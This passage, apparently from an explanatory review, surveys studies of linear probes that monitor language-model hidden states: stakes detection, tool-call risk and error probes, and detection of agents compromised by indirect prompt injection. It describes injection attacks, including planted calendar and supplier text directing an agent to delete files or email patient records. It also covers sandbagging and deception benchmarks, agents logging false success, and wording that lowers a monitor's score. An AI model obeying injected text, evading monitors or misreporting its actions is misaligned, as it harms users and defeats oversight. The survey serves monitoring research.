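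They then compared six ways of turning the hidden states of a whole conversation into one score. Let x_s be the hidden state at token s in a conversation of S tokens. Five of the six probes compute a score for each token, z_s = w · x_s, and combine these token scores into a single number f. The sigmoid function turns f into the final score σ(f). (The formulas in the study leave out the bias.)

Suppose a conversation has five tokens with scores 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, so one token looks alarming and the rest look harmless.

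| Probe | Formula for f | f in the example | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_S) / S | 0 | 0.50 |
| Max | The largest z_s | 4 | 0.98 |
| Last token | z_S | −1 | 0.27 |
| Max of rolling means | The largest average of T consecutive token scores | 1.5 (T = 2) | 0.82 |
| Softmax | Σ a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(z_s / φ) / Σ exp(z_t / φ) | 1.02 (φ = 5) | 0.74 |

The mean probe averages the scores of all the tokens, so four harmless tokens cancel the alarming one. The max probe uses only the highest score. The rolling probe averages the scores within a sliding window and uses the highest average, which comes from the most alarming passage. The study used a window of 40 tokens.

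The softmax probe computes a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more. The temperature φ, which the researchers set to 5, determines how much more. In the example, exp(4/5) is 2.23 for the first token and exp(−1/5) is 0.82 for each of the other four. These five numbers add up to 5.50, so the first token gets a weight of 2.23 / 5.50, or 0.405, and the others share the remaining 0.595. The weighted average is 0.405 × 4 − 0.595 × 1, or about 1.02, and its sigmoid is 0.74. A temperature of 1 would give 0.98, like the max probe, while a very high temperature would give nearly equal weights and so nearly the same result as the mean.

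The attention probe separates how alarming a token is from how much it should count. It has two lists of weights, w_v for the first question and w_q for the second:

f = Σ a_s (w_v · x_s), with a_s = exp(w_q · x_s) / Σ exp(w_q · x_t).

Suppose w_v again produces the values 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1. If w_q gives the first token a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1, then f is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 and the final score is 0.88. If it gives the first token 0.1 and each of the others 0.225, then f is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38. The same alarming token can therefore lead to a high or low score, depending on its weight.

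### Why the probes that weigh the whole conversation did best

The attention, softmax and mean probes performed best and differed only slightly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development samples, above 0.95, so the researchers used it for most of their further experiments. Softmax was slightly better on the test sets. The mean probe was best when training data were very scarce, since the other two needed about 100 examples to outperform it.

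McKenzie and colleagues attribute the success of these three probes to their use of every token, because the stakes often become clear only from the whole conversation. They illustrate this with two prompts and the weights that the attention probe gave each word. In a prompt about laundering money, the probe gave "launder" and "money" high scores for stakes and a lot of weight, so it classified the prompt as high stakes. In the other prompt, "jammer" had the highest score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low stakes.

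A max probe cannot make this kind of adjustment after it has computed the token scores. Its score can only stay the same or rise as a conversation gets longer, because each new token is another chance for a high score. This is a disadvantage in long conversations, although a max probe still uses some context because each hidden state reflects the words before it. On the medical conversations in MTS Dialog, the max and rolling probes came close to the best probes, and the researchers suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words.

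The last-token probe did badly throughout. A linear probe at layer 31 apparently can't read the stakes reliably from the last hidden state alone. That state probably contains the necessary information, since the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that it normally identifies the entire prompt, but combining the scores of many tokens makes the information easier to use.

The small difference between softmax and mean is less surprising than the five-token example suggests, because softmax at a temperature of 5 behaves much like an average in long conversations when token scores are about the size of those in the example. If the conversation had one token with a score of 4 and 99 with a score of −1, the mean probe would give 0.28 and the softmax probe 0.30, while the max probe would still give 0.98. Real probes may produce quite different token scores, because each learns weights that suit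 its way of combining the scores.

Other researchers have since tried more designs. Kramár and colleagues list exponential moving averages, in which each new token updates a running average and older tokens count for less. They also mention sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a large set of features, with only a few active at once. McKenzie and colleagues decided against sparse autoencoders because other studies had found them unreliable for monitoring.

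### How the probes compared with text monitors

The probes' average AUROC was about 0.916 across the six test sets. The average gives every dataset the same weight, so the 86 conversations in MTS Dialog count as much as the 2,984 in Anthropic HH-RLHF. The probes did worse on these six unfamiliar datasets than on new synthetic messages, where their AUROC was above 0.99.

Probes on other models gave similar results, with an average AUROC of 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The method therefore works on more than one model and doesn't require a very large one.

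McKenzie and colleagues compared the Llama-3.3-70B probes with text monitors from the Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes had a higher average AUROC than all the 1-billion-parameter monitors, the prompted Llama-8B and both versions of Gemma-12B. The finetuned Llama-8B and the prompted Gemma-27B and Llama-70B tended to do better than the probes. Overall, the probes were about as good as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

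This ranking depends partly on how well the researchers set up each monitor. The finetuned Gemma-12B did worse than the smaller finetuned Llama-8B, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't found the best training settings for it. Changing only the number of examples it processed before each weight update moved the AUROC on one dataset from below 0.7 to around 0.9. They didn't finetune Gemma-27B or Llama-70B, for technical reasons. The prompted monitors, especially the smaller ones, were sensitive to their instructions. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions and kept the one that worked best for each model on the development samples available at the time. A developer who put more work into a mid-sized text monitor might well get it to beat the probe.

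The most informative comparison is with Llama-3.3-70B itself. When the researchers prompted it to call a conversation "high" or "low", its answers ranked the conversations better than a probe on its hidden states did. The size of the difference is unclear because the study gives two figures for the prompted model. An appendix reports an average AUROC of 0.929, which is 0.013 above the probe, but a table elsewhere lists 0.970, which is 0.054 above it. The probe's advantage in this experiment is that it needs less computation, since prompting requires the model to process the conversation a second time with new instructions.

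Results also varied between datasets. On Aya Redteaming, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 and clearly beat every text monitor except Llama-70B. Many prompts in this dataset depend on cultural knowledge. One asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that what counts as high stakes is especially unclear in this dataset and may vary between language models. As evidence, they note that the best classifiers, the probes and the prompted Llama-70B, were all based on the same model.

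On Mental Health, the other dataset without development samples, the probes did worse than every text monitor, except that the softmax probe beat the finetuned Llama-1B. The researchers say they don't know why, but the individual errors offer some clues. Many false alarms came from very short posts without context, such as a question about a schedule. Others came from long posts about depression that mixed alarming phrases with polite or hopeful ones. The synthetic training messages also didn't cover psychological harm as a topic.

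The average of 0.916 is a poor predictor of how well a probe will do on a new source of conversations, since the probes' best and worst results relative to text monitors both came from the strictest tests. ToolACE poses a different problem, because the stakes of a tool call can depend on where the operator has deployed the model.

### Whether the probe only detects certain words

Even after filtering, individual words in GPT-4o's messages are strong clues to the stakes. A classifier based only on word counts labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. The strongest indicators of high stakes included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. A probe could get most of the synthetic messages right by responding to the same words, so its near-perfect AUROC on those messages is weak evidence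 that it recognises dangerous situations.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this possibility by training a word-based classifier on the same messages and running it on the six test sets. They used TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which gives each word in a text a value such as

(number of times the word occurs in the text) × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If "emergency" appeared in 80 of 8,000 messages, one occurrence would be worth ln(100), or about 4.6. A word that appeared in every message would be worth nothing. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups, then separated the high-stakes messages from the low-stakes ones. This was the best of several word-based classifiers that the researchers tried, and the attention probe far outperformed it on the test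 sets.

The comparison with TF-IDF shows that the probe does more than look for words from the training messages, but not that it understands situations in any deep sense. Some of its advantage could come from recognising related words, because a language model's hidden states tend to be similar for words with related meanings. A TF-IDF classifier that learns about "emergency" learns nothing about "haemorrhage" if that word never appeared in training. Testing a classifier that averages a fixed vector for each word, regardless of context, would help to show how much of the advantage comes from related words and how much from context. The finetuned monitors with 1 billion parameters are a tougher comparison than TF-IDF because they can interpret words in context, and the probes beat them on average.

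The probe still makes mistakes that look like reactions to single words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find its weaknesses. In one, someone asks whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit. The attention probe classified this prompt as high stakes, but its classification changed to low stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

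The probe also made the opposite mistake, scoring serious conversations too low when they contained reassuring words. Describing a wound as minor could lower the score even if the situation was dangerous, and so could ethical-sounding language in a request for help with wrongdoing. Jokes sometimes had a similar effect. The score could also be too low when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as when a message began by asking for a holiday itinerary and ended with the harmful request.

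The way the attention probe combines tokens plausibly explains this last type of error. The weights a_s always add up to 1, so any weight on the itinerary leaves less for the harmful request. The max probe would not have this problem, but it would be even more likely to raise an alarm about the emergency exit.

The handwritten prompts were designed to find failures, so they don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary conversations. But they suggest that a user could lower the score on purpose by choosing the right words, without access to the model's hidden states.

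### What the labels measure

Every AUROC in the study measures agreement with GPT-4o. Its brief instructions asked it to judge whether the situation was high stakes, using its prior knowledge, and to give a reason, a rating and a confidence. Because GPT-4o rated both the training and the test conversations, a probe that learned its peculiarities would score higher on the test sets for reproducing them.

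The researchers checked the labels by rating a small sample from each test set themselves, with two people rating each conversation. When they converted the ratings to high or low, the human raters agreed with GPT-4o in 86.7% of cases and with each other in 77.6%. If each rater independently departed from GPT-4o's label in 13.3% of cases, two raters would agree with probability 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77%, because they agree when both follow the label or both depart from it. The figures are therefore what one would expect if GPT-4o's labels matched the raters' common understanding of high stakes and each rater added some errors or personal judgements.

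This check is limited because the raters were the study's own main contributors, who had discussed the concept and designed the labels, and because the samples were small, leaving a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points on the 86.7% and 14 on the 77.6%. Agreement also varied by dataset. The raters agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 93% of the medical reports in MT Samples but on only 75% of the prompts in Aya Redteaming, where they agreed with each other just 58% of the time, not much better than chance. The probe's AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming therefore shows that it reproduces GPT-4o's labels, but whether those labels are right is partly a matter of opinion.

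The labels also limit what the experiment can show about hidden states. GPT-4o assigned them from the text alone, so even a probe with a perfect AUROC would not have shown that hidden states contain information about the stakes that is missing from the text. Showing this would require labels from another source, such as what the model did next or what happened to the user afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their post and leave to future work the question of whether access to a model's internals has advantages other than efficiency. They suggest looking for things a monitor can't see in the output, such as deceptive reasoning or details the model has left out.

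### Stakes ratings and deceptive behaviour

Deception is a natural candidate for such a label because it concerns what the model does rather than how serious the user's situation is. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour on the MASK benchmark and on four sets of tests from earlier deception research. They calculated the average deception score at each level of stakes.

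| Dataset | Relation between stakes and deception |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | Deception rises with the stakes |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | Deception rises with the stakes |
| Roleplaying | No clear relation |
| MASK | No clear relation |
| AI Audit (telling an auditor about a possible breach of the rules) | Deception falls as the stakes rise |

Each dataset induces deception in a different way, which may explain why the results differ so much. The researchers describe the relationship as very unclear and recommend combining stakes probes with separate probes for deception.

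The comparison used only GPT-4o's ratings, not probe scores, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a stakes probe responds to deception, even in the two datasets where stakes and deception rose together. A probe that closely matches GPT-4o's ratings on ordinary user messages might not match them as well on these tests, which put the model in artificial situations unlike anything in the training data.

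## Tests on conversations in which the model uses tools

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on single messages, none of which involved tools. A model with tools can do more harm than one that only gives advice, because it can move money, delete files or send emails. Its operator therefore has good reason to monitor the stakes of its conversations, but there is much less evidence that probes can do this than for ordinary chat. The only direct test is on ToolACE, one of the six test sets. In three studies from 2026, researchers also probed models that call tools, but for related properties rather than stakes.

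### What a probe reads in a tool-use conversation

A tool-use conversation usually starts with descriptions of the functions the model can call. The user makes a request, the model writes a call with a function name and arguments, and other software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as text. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has an assistant with three functions, *check_stock*, *order_drug* and *send_email*. A pharmacist writes that insulin is running out and asks for 200 vials. The model calls *check_stock*, which returns a stock of 11 vials, and then calls *order_drug*.

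The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the hidden states at the function descriptions contain nothing about the pharmacist's request, but they can still affect the score. Suppose the descriptions take up 600 tokens with a token score of −1 each, and the request and the calls take up 100 tokens with a score of 4 each. A mean probe would average these to (−600 + 400) / 700, or about −0.29, and give a final score of 0.43, compared with 0.98 without the descriptions. An attention probe could learn to give function descriptions little weight, but only if its training messages include some.

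Researchers also have to choose when to read the hidden states. Just before a tool call, the operator can still prevent it, but the model has not yet written the arguments. At the last token of the call, the hidden state can reflect the arguments, and the software has not yet run the function. After the result comes back, the probe can use the most information, but an order or payment may already have gone through.

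### Four things a monitor could look for

In the pharmacy example, "detecting danger" could mean at least four things.

| Target | Question | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the situation | Could the model's actions have serious consequences? | Yes, from the first message, because patients need insulin |
| Consequence of the next call | Would this call change something important? | No for *check_stock*, yes for *order_drug* |
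| Error in the call | Does the call fail to do what the user asked? | Yes, if the model orders 20 vials instead of 200 |
| Compromise of the agent | Is the model obeying instructions planted in something it read? | Yes, if a supplier's message tells it to email patient records to a stranger and it calls *send_email* |

High-stakes situations, consequential tool calls, incorrectly formatted calls and attacks on the agent are different targets, and a probe's AUROC for one is weak evidence of how well it would detect another. A consequential call makes the situation high stakes, but many calls in high-stakes situations are harmless lookups. Software that only checks a call's format would accept a correctly formatted order for 20 vials. An attacker can mislead an agent even when its user only wanted to know the date of a yoga class.

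### The ToolACE results

ToolACE contains more than 11,000 synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools, many of them with several turns. McKenzie and colleagues correctly list it as synthetic in their paper, but their post about the study describes all six test sets as real-world data. They used 734 conversations for testing and 328 for development. The test conversations are on average about eight times as long as the training messages. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their vocabulary and that of the training data is 2.11, the second-largest among the test sets after MTS Dialog.

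McKenzie and colleagues show the AUROC for ToolACE in a chart but don't state the number. They report 0.95 for Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 for Aya Redteaming, and the average over all six datasets is 0.916, so the other four, including ToolACE, must average about 0.91. They describe the probes' results on ToolACE as roughly in line with those of the text monitors, though with some loss of performance. Text monitors could also do poorly on tool use. ToolACE was the dataset on which the finetuned Gemma-12B's result depended heavily on its training settings.

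The probes missed many of the high-stakes conversations in ToolACE. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to stakes that depend on where the operator has deployed the model. In their example, an agent provides real-time trading information for a financial technology company. Looking up a share price is normally routine, but it is high stakes here because the company's customers may trade on the answer. The system prompt may not fully describe this context.

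That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o assigned the labels from the conversations alone. If a conversation contained clues to the deployment, such as a function for live market data, the probe had the same clues in its input and failed to use them. Better training data might correct this. If there were no clues, the label must have rested on a guess about the context, and another reader could reasonably have rated the conversation as low stakes. The operator would then have to supply the missing context, for example in the system prompt.

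The threshold may also have contributed to the misses. Across the test sets, the probes generally rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did. A probe that rates stakes too low can miss a high-stakes conversation at a threshold of 0.5, even if it ranks that conversation above every low-stakes one.

An operator can also teach a probe about its deployment by adding training examples. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on labelled conversations from the four test sets that had development samples. As few as 32 conversations improved the average AUROC, and with more the probes scored higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The paper reports only the average over the four sets, so it's unclear how much ToolACE benefited. At a trading company, a probe trained this way could learn to treat price lookups as high stakes even if the prompt never mentioned the company. The same probe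 would then give false alarms if someone used it to monitor a tutor that teaches children about the stock market.

### How far to trust the ToolACE labels

When McKenzie and colleagues rated a sample of ToolACE conversations themselves, their high-or-low judgements matched GPT-4o's in 87% of cases and each other's in 79% (31 of 39 conversations, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points). On the scale from 1 to 10, two raters differed by 1.8 points on average. The labels are thus a reasonable guide to how people would rate the conversations, but these raters, like GPT-4o, saw only the text. Someone who knew how the company used the agent might rate the conversations differently.

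The researchers left out ambiguous conversations, which removed some of the most relevant cases. A careful rater might, for example, give a middling score to a price lookup when the user's purpose is unclear. The remaining conversations are evenly split between high and low stakes. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it means the results don't show how many false alarms an operator would get per real case, since most of a working agent's tool calls may well be routine.

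Each conversation also has only one label. A probe can get the label right without identifying which of several calls makes the conversation dangerous, so the test doesn't show whether it could warn an operator in time. Llama-3.3-70B didn't write the calls in ToolACE. Its hidden states were recorded while it processed another system's conversations, and they might be different when it is choosing actions itself.

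### Predicting how risky the next call will be

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) probed two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, on recorded multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. At each step, they cut off the conversation before the model's next output, averaged the hidden states of the last 32 tokens at several layers, and converted the averages into features with sparse autoencoders. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 of these features to predict whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk, and a separate probe to predict whether the model needed a tool at all.

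Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign tools to risk tiers. The low tier has 920 tools that only retrieve information. The medium tier has 27 that create or write something limited, such as a text file, and the high tier has 21 for logging in, contacting people or running code. The table shows how the probe classified calls in new conversations for GPT-OSS.

| True risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
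|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 calls) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 calls) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 calls) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe was right in 90.3% of cases, but rating every call as low risk would have been right in 88.8%, so the probe's results on high-risk calls are more useful. It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls (71%) and wrongly rated 20 other calls as high risk. The results for Gemma were similar, with an accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 86.7% for rating every call as low risk, and 61 of 89 high-risk calls identified.

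Probes on the original hidden states did better, with accuracies of 94.0% for GPT-OSS and 96.3% for Gemma, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the sparse features because a person can inspect them after an alarm. For Gemma, the features that best predicted risk concerned passwords, usernames and logging in. They take this as a sign that the probe picks up the likely consequences of an action from the context. But the high tier includes tools for changing passwords and registering users, so a probe that only recognised conversations about passwords would also do well. Testing a classifier based on word counts would have helped to rule this out, but they compared only the two kinds of probe.

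These labels also put a stock-price lookup in the low tier, whereas McKenzie and colleagues use it as an example of high stakes. Both can be right, because the lookup changes nothing, but someone may lose money if the answer is wrong. In one of Tatsat and Shater's examples, a user asks for the finances of several companies, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.99 that the lookups are low risk. A monitor that paused only high-risk calls would let an agent at a trading firm keep delivering wrong prices.

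The probe did much worse on conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of how well models call functions. Without retraining, its ratings matched the expected tier in 46.6% of cases for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. The probes on the original hidden states did so in only slightly more than half. Tatsat and Shater had to use rules of thumb to map BFCL's tools onto their three tiers, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than the probes.

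In one BFCL conversation about share trading, the agent places an order, looks up its details, cancels it, checks the account and opens a support ticket. The labels mark only placing the order as high risk, but the probe rated all five steps high. It may have been responding to the trading situation rather than to each call. One conversation can't establish this, but it would explain how a probe could be useful for detecting stakes and still be a poor guide to which calls to block.

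### Detecting calls that are wrong

In the pharmacy example, someone also has to notice if the model orders 20 vials instead of 200. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect such errors in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They gave 750 BFCL tasks to each of 18 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most tasks involved Python functions, and the rest Java or JavaScript. BFCL's automatic checker sorted the results into correct calls and six types of error: unreadable syntax, an argument of the wrong data type, an invented function or argument name, an unnecessary call, a missing argument, and a wrong value. Software can catch some of these errors before running the function. Wrong values and unnecessary calls are harder to catch because the call looks normal.

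The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 70% of the calls and tested it on the other 30%. They excluded models that failed on about a fifth or more of the tasks from this analysis, so the results apply to fairly reliable models.

Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. The best results came from middle and late layers, and probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. Catching 90% of the wrong calls still meant flagging about 34% of the correct calls for the larger models and 50 to 60% for the smaller ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a probe on one of the larger models would catch 90 of them and also flag about 306 correct calls. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers an automatic second check, but not if a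 person has to review every flagged call.

Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three types of error and tested them on the other three. For example, they trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. Many probes still had an AUROC above 0.75, and probes on larger models did better. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned something general about incorrect calls.

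There is a simpler possibility, however. The models made far more errors in Java and JavaScript than in Python, so a probe could score well by recognising the programming language. The study's accuracy figures for Llama-3.3-70B make it possible to calculate how well:

| Language | Wrong calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 42 | 58 |
| JavaScript | 12 | 38 |
| Python | 25 | 575 |

A classifier that ranked these calls only by programming language, with Java highest, then JavaScript, then Python, would have an AUROC of 0.78. The figure for Qwen3-8B is also 0.78. Recognising the language could also help a probe with unfamiliar types of error, if those errors were also more common in Java and JavaScript. The probes may not have used this shortcut, but an AUROC slightly above 0.80 is weak evidence that they detect the errors themselves. Testing the probes separately on each language would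 show whether they do.

The combined score also doesn't show how well the probes detect the errors that matter most to an operator. For Llama-3.3-70B, a little under half of the errors were wrong values, and most of the others were wrong data types or unreadable syntax. A probe would add little if it detected only the errors that a format check would catch anyway.

Probes on the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B detected errors much better (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than probes on Hermes 3, a version of the same base model with extra training in tool use (0.72 to 0.83). But the main analysis excluded Llama-3.1-8B and other models because they made too many errors. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were arguments of the wrong data type, so its probes may have had an easier task.

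### Meeting an attack and acting on it

An agent that calls its functions correctly can still act for an attacker, because the emails, web pages and files it reads may contain text that tells it to do something its user never asked for. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents against it by planting an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return. In one task, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and text in the calendar tells the agent to delete a file.

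Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, used AgentDojo to separate two properties that earlier tests had often mixed up. Exposure means that the agent has read an attacker's instructions, and commitment means that it follows them. The main experiment ran each of 40 office tasks with each of 6 attacks, and also without an attack. The agent, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, made an unsafe call in 141 of the 240 attacked cases and ignored the attack in the other 99.

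Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. The probe flagged all 141 before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. It had mainly learned to detect exposure to an attack. Its AUROC was 1.000 for distinguishing attacked but safe cases from those without an attack, but only 0.672 for predicting which attacked cases would become unsafe.

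An invented example shows how this can happen. The probe scores cases along the direction given by the average hidden state of the unsafe cases minus the average of the other cases. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Reading an attack raises the first from 0 to 10, and an intention to follow it raises the second from 0 to 1. The unsafe cases average (10, 1). The other 139 cases include 40 without an attack, so they average about (7.1, 0). The difference is (2.9, 1), so reading an attack adds about 29 points to a case's score, while an intention to follow it adds only 1. If the first number also varies a little with the wording of the attack, that variation will outweigh the 1 point. When training includes only attacked cases, the difference is (0, 1), and reading an attack no longer affects the score.

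Sinha therefore retrained the probes only on attacked cases and repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The table gives AUROCs for scores taken before the unsafe tool call.

| Model | Trained on all cases: exposure | Trained on all cases: commitment | Trained on attacked cases only: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
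| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

For Mistral, the probe trained on all cases scored attacked but safe cases lower than cases without an attack, whereas an exposure detector would score them higher. For OLMo, the probe trained the same way detected both exposure and commitment. Training on a mixture of cases can therefore produce quite different monitors, even when the labels follow the same rule.

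The last column makes the benefit of retraining look larger than it is, because Sinha also switched to a stronger type of probe, logistic regression. With the original type of probe, retraining raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763, but OLMo's only from 0.785 to 0.792. The choice of training cases matters for Qwen, but most of OLMo's improvement came from the stronger probe.

A classifier based on TF-IDF word values, trained on the same attacked cases, reached an AUROC of 0.855 for Qwen, practically the same as the probe. Sinha concludes that the improvement doesn't come from access to the model's internals. When Sinha prompted Qwen to estimate how likely it was to comply, its estimates had an AUROC of only 0.615.

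When Sinha tested the best probe on four differently worded attacks, its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.572, little better than guessing. The simpler probe still had an AUROC of 0.756 and the TF-IDF classifier 0.794, but only 33 of these 160 cases were unsafe. None of the attackers tried to evade the monitor. The labels covered only which tool the model chose, so a case would not count as unsafe if an agent had to send an email for its user and sent it to the attacker's address instead.

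Sinha suggests that mixed training data may explain some disappointing results in other studies. In a study by Fomin and colleagues (2026), a probe that separated constructed examples perfectly fired in none of 342 test cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha did not rerun that experiment, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### What a better test of stakes would contain

A stakes probe could fail in the same way as the exposure detector. If all the high-stakes conversations in its training data offer payment functions and none of the low-stakes ones do, it may learn to detect payment functions. A test can reveal this by using the same functions in different deployments:

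| Deployment | Next call | Stakes of the situation | Effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom game with pretend money | Look up a share price | Low | None |
| Classroom game with pretend money | Place an order | Low | Changes a pretend account |
| Trading firm | Look up a share price | High | None |
| Trading firm | Place an order | High | Spends real money |

A probe that detects stakes should give both classroom cases low scores and both trading cases high ones. If its scores instead depend on which function is called, it is detecting something closer to the consequence of the next call. Each case should come in two versions, one with a system prompt that describes the deployment and one without. The versions without a description would show how often the stakes can't be determined from the conversation alone. People who know the deployment should label the cases, and the test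 should keep those they find ambiguous.

The monitored model should write its own tool calls and receive real results. A result, such as the amount of an invoice, can change the stakes, so researchers should score the conversation after the request, before each call and after each result. At each point, they should separately label the stakes, the consequence of the call, any error in it and any sign of an attack. They should also keep some tools and some whole areas of work out of the training data, since Tatsat and Shater's risk probe and Sinha's best probe both lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar material.

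Finally, the text monitors in the comparison also need the function descriptions and results as input, and one of them should be a simple word-based classifier like the one that matched Sinha's probe.

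## Hidden states compared with the text and with the model's own answers

In Sinha's experiment on attacked agents, a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probe. Other researchers reported in 2026 that probes did much better, some comparing them with classifiers that read the text and others with what the model itself said or did. An ideal reader of the complete text could match any probe, so each of these gaps reflects a limitation of the method the probe was compared with. A classifier may have had too little text or training, or the researchers may have asked the model the wrong question.

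### Harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful

In many datasets of harmful and harmless requests, the two kinds use different words, so a classifier can do well just by recognising words. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, uses the same alarming words in both kinds, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models, which have had no chat training. Each probe used the average hidden state of the prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The text classifiers used TF-IDF values for words, pairs of words or short sequences of characters, and the one based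 on characters did best. For a second test, Tsatsos trained on all of XSTest and tested on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. OR-Bench's moderation process had judged 655 of these prompts toxic and 1,319 safe, although the safe ones sound harmful. The table gives AUROCs.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
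| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier on all eight groups. On OR-Bench, all the scores fell, and the probes' scores fell more than the text classifier's. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03 ahead, and its confidence interval overlapped with the text classifier's. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to whether a prompt sounds harmful. The stakes probe made a similar mistake when it flagged a food delivery at an emergency exit.

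Tsatsos also cites an earlier study by Cheng Wang and colleagues on malicious requests, in which word-count classifiers matched the probes and both failed on new kinds of data. The probes' advantage on XSTest is therefore real, but it depends on a test set designed to make word counting fail.

Word-count classifiers are also a weak baseline. The ones in this experiment were trained on 450 prompts and no other text, while the probes used hidden states from networks trained on huge amounts of text. Any other language model applied to the prompts would have the same advantage. A classifier built on a separate pretrained model would show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

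Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, included such a classifier in a study of requests to agents. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the outside world, as booking a flight does but looking one up does not. They trained probes on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and tested them on 920 others. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

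The probes answered all three questions correctly for 92.5 to 94.8% of requests. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests reached 83.3% with word counts and 86.0% with word counts and short character sequences. A classifier based on E5, a separate language model that turns a text into a vector, reached 84.1%. Pretraining alone therefore did not close the gap, although E5 is much smaller than the probed models. A text monitor of similar size to the probed models might have closed it, since a finetuned Llama-8B tended to beat the probes on Llama-70B in the stakes experiment.

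Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user writes that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check an inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The probes got all three labels right on 58 to 62% of these requests, and the text classifiers did so on 36 to 39%. The probes depended less on surface wording, but they still lost about a third of their accuracy.

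Text classifiers have the practical advantage that they keep working when an operator replaces the monitored model. A probe might not, because the new model has different hidden states. Tsatsos tested this by applying each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on movement along the direction set by its weights, so rotation into other directions doesn't affect it. Both successors were trained from the same base, so the result doesn't cover a switch to an unrelated model.

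### Phone actions that fail silently

An agent's record of its work can differ from what happened. For example, a phone agent might tap the Wi-Fi switch and log that Wi-Fi is on, when the tap didn't register and the screen still shows "Off". In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied how such conflicts affect decision models, which choose between fixed options, such as stopping or continuing, without writing a reply. They took text descriptions of real phone screens from 245 apps and made five versions of each case.

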